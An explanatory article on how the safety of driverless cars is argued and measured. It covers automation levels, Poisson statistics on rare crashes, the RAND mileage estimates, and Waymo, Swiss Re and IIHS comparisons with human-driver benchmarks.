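# Crash statistics and safety cases for automated driving

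## What has to be shown before a car drives itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task under stated conditions, without human supervision. Companies in the United States, China and the Gulf carry paying passengers in cars driven by an ADS, with nobody in the driver's seat. Each company had to decide to remove the human driver before its cars had driven far enough for crash counts to establish whether doing so was safe.

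The early record of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, illustrates the gap. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars covered about 74,000 miles there that year with no human driver, according to company figures collected in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The US road death rate in 2020 was 1.34 per 100 million miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 74,000 miles would bring about 0.001 deaths. Even cars ten times as deadly as average would almost certainly have had no fatal crashes that year.

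By 2024 Waymo was driving 20.9 million driverless miles a year in Phoenix, enough to learn a good deal about common crashes. But this was four years after the decision to remove the driver. A developer making that decision needs other evidence beforehand, and a way to judge when there is enough of it.

### Assistance and automation

Engineers and regulators mostly sort driving automation by the six levels in J3016, a standard from SAE International. The levels depend on how the system and the human divide the work.

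| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system at any moment |
| 3 | Drives, under stated conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives, under stated conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if it has to | Nothing; may be absent |
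| 5 | Does the same wherever and whenever a human could drive | Nothing; may be absent |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The human is still the driver, however much of the steering the system does, and the maker can rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. J3016 applies the term ADS to Levels 3 to 5. Safety at Level 3 still depends partly on how quickly someone who has been reading, for example, can take the wheel again. At Levels 4 and 5, the developer cannot rely on a human to take over.

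About half of the new cars in the world in 2025 had Level 2 assistance systems, according to the International Energy Agency, as reported in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Level 3 is much scarcer. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* mentions that a Level 3 fleet from the Chinese carmaker BAIC had covered a little over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026. Teoh and colleagues note that Level 4 is the highest level on the road anywhere.

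A car's automation level describes what its maker has committed it to doing without human help, not how well it drives. A Level 4 car with a test driver at the wheel is still Level 4.

The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, places, weather, speeds and times in which an ADS is designed to work. According to Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026), a robotaxi company maps its service area in fine detail, the car never leaves that area, and some companies exclude freeways or complicated left turns at first. Waymo's driverless cars kept off freeways through 2024. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they later drove on freeways, stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and returned at the end of July. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas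 within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Any safety claim therefore needs to include where and in what conditions the car drives, and it can go out of date quickly.

### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, the largest American operator, is present in 15 US cities, according to Alphabet results reported in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown by city from September that adds up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month. The International Energy Agency estimates that there are about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide lead in China and have expanded into the Gulf, where WeRide and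 Uber run a driverless service in Abu Dhabi. According to Mynet, Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 cars early in the year.

These figures are hard to compare. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, a summary of Baidu's quarterly results, that Apollo Go had driven over 390 million automated kilometres (some 240 million miles) by the end of October, but this total may include trips with a safety operator aboard. Apollo Go's 30 cities include places where it is only testing. If AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* is correct, Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis registered in Texas on 10 November and Waymo had 1,297, but registration does not show that a car runs without a human. Miles matter most for calculating crash rates, and Teoh and colleagues found that only Waymo published enough mileage data to work with. The United States has no national rule requiring companies to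 report their miles.

### Hazard, risk and what is left over

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm. If a car brakes hard on a clear road because its sensors register a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle, the hard braking is the hazard. It hurts nobody on an empty street, but with a van close behind, it can cause a collision and a neck injury. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity.

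Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles, that another car is following too closely in one of every 20 such cases, and that the follower fails to stop in one of every 50 of those. The result is one rear-end crash every 10 million miles. If the developer makes the software wait until a second sensor confirms the obstacle, and this cuts false braking to a tenth, the crash rate falls to one every 100 million miles. The risk that remains after all such measures is called the residual risk. It has to include any risk the measures themselves add. In this example, waiting for the second sensor delays braking by a fraction of a second even when the obstacle is real, such as a child in the road.

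No developer can eliminate all risk from a moving car. The main automotive safety standards therefore aim for the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that society judges unacceptable. Arithmetic alone can't set that threshold. Few people would object to a slow bump from behind every 100 million miles, but far more would object to a child being struck at the same rate because the software was waiting for confirmation. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether to launch given the same risk estimate.

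### Evidence before and after launch

Before launch, a developer can analyse what would happen if each part of the system failed or misread the scene. It can also test the system in simulation, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a human ready to intervene. This evidence is available in time to inform the launch decision, but design analysis and staged tests cover only the situations that engineers thought to include, and supervised driving covers only those the cars happen to meet. Crash rates from driverless service reflect whatever happens on the road, including situations nobody foresaw, but the data accumulate slowly, and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

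Supervised driving only partly gets around this problem, because the crash record of a car with a specialist at the wheel measures the two of them together. When a supervisor grabbed the wheel to avoid an imminent collision and the car crashed anyway, Teoh and colleagues sensibly counted the automation as in operation. But no crash database includes the collisions that the supervisor prevented, which matter most when deciding whether to remove the supervisor.

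Companies introduce automated driving in stages. Waymo says its system goes through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. In July 2026 it was starting to run a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist aboard. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it was preparing to offer driverless rides to employees first and the public later. Each stage exposes more people and yields more evidence, so the line between before and after deployment is blurred. Waymo now claims large reductions in injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles, evidence that nobody had at the earlier stages.

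Individual crashes also provide evidence, alongside crash rates. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, and a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues observe that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. Two crashes are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but they can still reveal a particular way of failing, which a good average does not resolve.

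A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts analysis, test results and mileage in one place, so that someone outside the project can check whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Counting rare events

The usual measure of crash experience is events per million miles. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and reported 201 collisions to the state's Public Utilities Commission. That is 6.0 collisions per million miles, the rate Hubbard reports.

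A crash rate per mile depends on which events and which miles are counted. The Commission counts any contact, however minor. Teoh and colleagues reviewed crash reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% of Level 4 crash involvements were even possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to have called the police. The choice of miles matters because Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of that California driving, when a crash could not have injured anyone inside them.

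Then there is luck. The same cars on the same roads might have had 190 collisions that quarter, or 215. The standard way to handle this is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen one at a time, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number of events (the rate times the miles), the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

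In this model the standard deviation of a count, its typical scatter, is the square root of λ, which is roughly 14 for a count of about 201. Two standard deviations either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 173 to 229 collisions, or 5.2 to 6.9 per million miles. The 95% means that if one could rerun the quarter many times and work out an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often read it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies in this particular interval, which is a slightly different claim and needs an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand.

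A confidence interval accounts only for chance. In the previous quarter Waymo reported 291 collisions on about 28 million miles, a little over 10 per million, with an interval of roughly 9.1 to 11.5. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The software may have improved, and the mix of roads changed as freeway driving stopped and restarted. The share of empty miles also rose, although Hubbard points out that collisions per ride fell too, by about 29%. Whatever the cause, the rate was not steady across the half-year, so the model's first requirement was not met. Independence can also fail, because every car in a fleet may run the same faulty software on the same day.

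Deaths are far rarer than collisions. The United States had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, the latest full year available, or one for every 91 million miles. That was down from 1.19 in 2024. The 2025 rate is based on an estimated 36,640 deaths, a count NHTSA expects to revise slightly. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, gives a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. This should be compared with the rate of 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because the rate is usually higher in the second half of a year.

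The national rate is only roughly comparable to a robotaxi's because it covers motorcycles, heavy trucks and rural highways, and state rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A proper human benchmark, the human crash rate used for comparison with an ADS, needs to be adjusted to reflect roads and places similar to those where the ADS drives.

Even with the right benchmark, a small number of deaths leaves a fleet's true death rate very uncertain. If a fleet exactly as deadly as the national average drives 100 million miles, and each fatal crash kills one person for simplicity, the Poisson formula gives it a 33% chance of no deaths, 37% of one, 20% of two and 10% of three or more. If a fleet has one death over that distance, the square-root shortcut is inaccurate because the count is so low, but an exact calculation gives a 95% interval for its death rate of 0.03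 to 5.6 per 100 million miles. The lower end is below the rate in any American state, and the upper end is five times the national average.

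## How many miles a claim about safety needs

More miles narrow the range of death rates consistent with a fleet's record. The easiest case to calculate is a fleet with no fatal crashes, which gives the shortest distance that could support any claim about deaths.

### Driving without a death

Suppose a fleet's true rate is R deaths per mile and it drives n miles. The expected number of deaths is R times n, and the Poisson formula with k = 0 gives the probability of having none:

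P(0) = e^(−Rn)

This probability shrinks as the miles add up. When it reaches 5%, a fleet with a death rate of R or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of getting so far without a death. If the fleet has in fact had none, a statistician can claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below R. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

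A fleet can show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below a given rate if it drives enough miles without a death. The number of miles needed is 2.996 divided by that rate, so a good rule of thumb is to divide three by the rate. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

The number of miles needed depends on the confidence level. At 99%, it is 422 million. At 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, it is only 64 million, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

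Passing at 95% confidence shows only that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate. To show that its rate is at most half the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 550 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance needed for the original claim from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers will often need these longer distances, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

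### The RAND study

The best-known study of the problem is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode since 2009, with 11 crashes. These were far too few miles to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock calculated how many would be enough. To convert miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any then known, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year.

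They calculated how far such a fleet would have to drive to show each of three things, with separate figures for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
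| What its rate is, to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is the zero-event bound. Kalra and Paddock derived it by multiplying together the chances of getting through each mile safely. For rare events, this gives the same answer as the Poisson formula.

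The middle row no longer assumes a perfect record and gives the miles needed to measure the fleet's death rate. If the fleet has x deaths, the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimated rate, is about 1.96/√x. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, and at the human rate a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many. Halving the margin to 10% would take four times the distance. A safer fleet has to drive further to reach the same percentage margin.

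The bottom row is closest to what regulators and passengers want to know. The test starts from the assumption that the fleet is no better than human drivers and asks whether the data are good enough to reject it. Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can declare a fleet safer when it isn't, and choosing 95% confidence limits the chance of this to 5%. It can also miss a real improvement. The probability of detecting an improvement that really exists is the test's statistical power, and Kalra and Paddock asked for 80%. With H for the human rate and L for the fleet's true rate, their formula is

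n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With H at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and L 20% lower, at 0.872, the result is 11.3 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 gives 5 billion, a figure that also appears in the study. At 5 billion miles the power is only 50%, so if a fleet were 20% safer, the test would fail to detect the difference half the time.

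A fleet needs billions of miles to show a one-fifth reduction in deaths because, over much shorter distances, chance variation is larger than the difference being measured. Over 275 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 3.0 for human drivers and 2.4 for the safer fleet. The difference is 0.6, but the fleet's count typically varies by about 1.5 through chance alone. Over 11.3 billion miles, the expected counts are 124 and 99, a difference of 25, while the typical chance variation is about 10. The difference grows in proportion to the miles driven, but chance variation grows only with their square root, so doubling the difference relative to chance variation takes four times as many miles.

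Kalra and Paddock called even these distances optimistic. Their method treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and might have kept falling. Instead it rose to 1.34 in 2020 and was back at 1.10 in 2025, so the mileages in the table are still about right. The method also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, although developers keep changing the software.

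It would take fewer miles to show only that the fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers, a test Kalra and Paddock mention. If a regulator would accept a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the fleet's true rate was 20% below the human rate, the gap to detect would double and the distance would fall to about 2.8 billion miles. Their hypothetical fleet would still need 130 years to drive that far.

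### Commoner crashes and larger improvements

Reported injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, so the same test needs about 1/71 as many miles. The size of the true improvement affects the required mileage even more. A fleet only 5% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive 215 billion miles to show the difference, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

The RAND formula gives too few miles when the claimed improvement is large. It relies on the square-root approximation for scatter, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only where more than 30 events are expected. For a fleet that is 80% less deadly than human drivers, the formula gives about 180 million miles. But a fleet no better than human drivers would be expected to have only two deaths over that distance and would have a 14% chance of having none, so even a record of zero deaths would not show with 95% confidence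 that a fleet is safer.

An exact Poisson calculation gives a requirement of about 580 million miles for a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and have a 5% chance of two or fewer, while the safer fleet would average 1.3 and have an 87% chance of two or fewer. Two deaths or fewer is therefore a workable pass mark. For a fleet that is 50% safer, the exact requirement is about 1.8 billion miles.

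A large reduction in common crashes can become clear after relatively few miles. After 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

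A few hundred million robotaxi miles can be compared with the trillions that Americans drive each year, although a common objection is that they can't. The size of the human total hardly matters for this kind of test because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which here is the robotaxi fleet. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than the human benchmark predicts. Its analysts kept those figures fixed and varied the number of human miles behind the benchmark. The difference was significant even with 10 million human miles, and beyond 100 million the confidence interval barely changed.

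Fleets have also grown far larger than the one RAND imagined. Waymo's total rose from 220.6 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, so it now covers the imagined fleet's yearly distance in less than six weeks. At that pace, the 161 million miles for injuries would take under ten months instead of seven years, although the 11 billion for deaths would still take more than 50 years. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not drive the necessary miles before releasing the cars, has held up, since Waymo drove all 271.3 million miles after removing the human driver.

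### What the record shows about deaths

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of the 275 million in the RAND table, a gap it would have closed in about a week at its current pace. If there had been no deaths over those miles, it could then just barely claim to be no deadlier than the average American driver.

Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles in its service areas to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. It includes them in the category "serious injury or worse". Its figures imply three crashes in that category, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark, so at most three were fatal. The number could be higher if any of the crashes for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report was fatal, because the category excludes those crashes.

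The number of fatal crashes to expect from human drivers is also uncertain. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring 3.0 deaths. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports 37,461 deaths in 34,439 fatal crashes in the United States in 2016, or 1.09 per crash. At that ratio, 3.0 deaths means about 2.7 fatal crashes. But a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, so the human figure has to count every vehicle involved. Waymo gives an average of 1.8 vehicles per police-reported crash. If that held for fatal crashes, the expected number of involvements would be 4.9. It is probably lower, since many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle, with or without a pedestrian. A reasonable range is 2.7 to 4.9 involvements, or 1.0 to 1.8 per 100 million miles.

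Local conditions could change that range a lot. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, compared fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, using crashes from 2023. Cars in Memphis were in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as cars in Boston. Most of the 50 areas had lower rates than the country as a whole, which would lower the number expected for Waymo. But surface streets, where Waymo has done most of its driving, averaged 2.3 times the rate of freeways. Weekend nights were 6.2 times as risky as weekday daytimes, so the hours when people take robotaxis also matter.

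With so few events, the interval has to come from the exact Poisson method. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the one observed, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the rate at which a count as high, or higher, would have a 2.5% chance. Over 271.3 million miles the possible counts give these results:

| Fatal crashes | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
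|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.23 to 3.2 |

If there have been one, two or three fatal crashes, the interval contains the whole human range of 1.0 to 1.8, and if there have been none, it excludes only the upper part of that range. So nobody can yet tell from deaths alone whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, more deadly or about the same. But if there have been at most three fatal crashes, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3.2 per 100 million miles, which would be well above the human range.

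If the cars are much safer than human drivers, the test may give an answer soon. Suppose they reduce fatal crashes by 80%, roughly the reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes. The test then needs enough miles that human drivers would be expected to have 6.3 fatal-crash involvements, which is 350 to 620 million miles depending on the benchmark. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance between late 2026 and early 2028. If the true reduction is 50%, it would reach the required distance between 2030 and 2034. Faster growth in mileage would bring both dates forward.

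Waymo states that it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, then tests an outcome once a power analysis suggests the test could detect a difference. This is good practice, because a company that checked its record every month and announced a result after a lucky run would claim success too often. It would be even better if someone other than Waymo had built the benchmarks.

### Failure rates that no test can reach

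Software engineers faced the same problem long before robotaxis. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The paper concerns systems such as flight controls, for which the usual target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-event bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running side by side.

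Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so independence is a strong assumption. Confirming it by testing would require measuring how often the versions fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the failures that nobody could measure before.

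Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing. Under a natural assumption about prior ignorance, that observer should give the system only about a one-half chance of running as long again without failing. Strong confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing would therefore need a failure-free record of more than a billion hours, or other evidence of equal strength. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that somebody might build a system that reliable, but argued that nobody could know beforehand that it was.

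Matching human drivers on deaths is a much easier target. At 25 miles per hour, one death in 91 million miles is one in about 3.6 million hours, or about 275 times as often as one in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of a few thousand cars might drive enough miles to measure its death rate.

The billion-hour problem recurs when a developer divides an overall target among separate hazards. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company aims for a tenth of the human death rate and divides that rate equally among 30 hazards, such as braking for no reason or failing to see a cyclist at night. Each hazard may then cause about one death in a billion hours. To confirm that rate for one hazard from driving data alone, the fleet would have to drive 75 billion miles without a death from that hazard, which would take about 370 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace.

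## How driverless crash rates compare with human drivers

Mileage data can show whether a fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, though they can't confirm the failure rate of every separate hazard. Estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had is harder than counting the fleet's, because nobody records ordinary driving as closely as robotaxi companies record theirs.

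Raw crash counts can be misleading. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, when Waymo drove more than 90 million miles, the rate was about eight crashes per million miles. That is about four times the rate for American drivers in 2022, who had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. Yet Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark predicts. The results conflict because the first comparison sets Waymo crashes listed in federal records against human crashes reported to police, and the two sources count different things.

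### Building a human benchmark

US data on robotaxi crashes come mainly from NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. Companies have to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. At first the order covered almost any contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Data on human crashes come mostly from police reports, which drivers generally have to make only after an injury or a certain amount of damage. The damage threshold is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

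Since 16 June 2025, the federal order's damage threshold has been close to the one for police reports, so raw totals from before and after that date aren't comparable. Waymo (2025) had to combine reports filed under both versions. The change matters less for serious crashes, because both versions require companies to report any alleged injury or airbag deployment. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

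Many crashes are also never reported to the police. In a 2023 report for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo cites the same report for two different estimates of the unreported share of crashes that only damage property, 60% and 69.7%. To correct for the missing injury crashes, Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. It doesn't correct the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human benchmarks for those are probably somewhat low. The 32% is a national estimate from police data, insurance data and a telephone survey, and the share could be quite different in San Francisco or Phoenix.

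Next come the roads. Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. Even within a county, dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis go where the passengers are. Waymo adjusts for this with a method that Chen and colleagues described in 2024. It divides the map into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the fleet's share of driving there:

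B = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Here B is the benchmark, h is the human crash rate in an area and w is the share of the fleet's miles driven there. In an invented example, human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown, so they average 2.8. The benchmark for a fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% above the unweighted human average but 38% below the benchmark.

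The weighting does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars could be driving more at night or driving worse at night, and nobody can tell which without hourly mileage.

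A benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi company records only its own cars. Suppose a robotaxi and another car each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, a rate of 0.5 per 100 miles. The company records one crash in its own car's 100 miles, a rate of 1 per 100 miles, so the robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as the average even though both cars have the same record. Counting vehicles removes the error, because two crashed vehicles in 200 miles is also 1 per 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

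In 2025, researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and elsewhere agreed on a checklist for studies comparing automated and human driving, called the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. They recommend matching the crash outcomes and mileage used for automated vehicles and the human benchmark, reconciling the reporting rules, and accounting for geography, road type and the operational design domain (ODD). They also recommend using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. For example, if one car goes a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

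Federal crash reports alone fall well short of the checklist's requirements. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the reports are useful for spotting failures but can't be used to rank companies, because a fleet's incident count depends on how much and where it drives, not just how well.

### Waymo's own results

In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. They also found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes. The advantage had not shrunk after two years of fast growth. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an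 earlier study by the same group, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds over 7.1 million miles.

Waymo applies the same methods in its regular data releases. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026 and pools all software versions. In the table below, the counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the benchmark as known.

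| Outcome | Waymo crashes (per million miles) | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 183 (0.67) | 1,024 (3.77) | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 (0.29) | 437 (1.61) | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.01) | 58 (0.21) | 95% (85 to 99%) |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark, and at this mileage the benchmark errors matter more. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark falls to 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%.

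The comparison also depends on location, because the human benchmark varies much more between areas than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, so an error in the San Francisco benchmark would affect the overall result. Excluding San Francisco, the reduction relative to human drivers is 73%, and it is still 60% if the correction for unreported crashes is also left out.

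When Waymo announced these results, it claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The figure is the difference between 1,024 and 183, assuming each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. But 841 is a central estimate of the avoided crashes, so the true number could be lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 513.

### Insurance claims

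Insurance records can be used to check crash comparisons without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. In a liability claim, someone seeks compensation for damage or injury from the party they hold responsible, so claims contain some information about fault, which Waymo's crash comparison does not include.

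A study published in 2024 covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this second study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

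The second study also compared Waymo with human drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, and these differences were statistically significant. This result is relevant to a criticism, reported by Infobae, that comparing a robotaxi full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

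If Waymo's property-damage rate was 12% of the overall human rate and 14% of the rate for newer cars, the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims than the whole population, and by the same calculation about 20% fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it could hardly account for a larger reduction. People who buy new cars may also drive differently, so the technology may not account for all of this modest gain.

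The Swiss Re results are not fully independent. Waymo employees co-wrote the second study, which Waymo's website describes as still under peer review. But an insurance claim usually starts with someone outside the company who wants money from it, so Waymo has less control over claims data than over its own crash reports.

### The IIHS study

In a separate comparison for IIHS, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes for human drivers. They read the robotaxi companies' federal crash reports and removed the incidents that an ordinary person would not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes had gone unreported.

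The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several updates on one crash, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened with the automation not engaged, or were not real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more reports lacked a usable description, which left 736.

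For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. A light knock can break an expensive sensor or leave the car unable to drive, so repair costs or towing can make a trivial crash look serious. The researchers always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

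Of the incidents reviewed, 80 were judged reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. The first two groups were counted together. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

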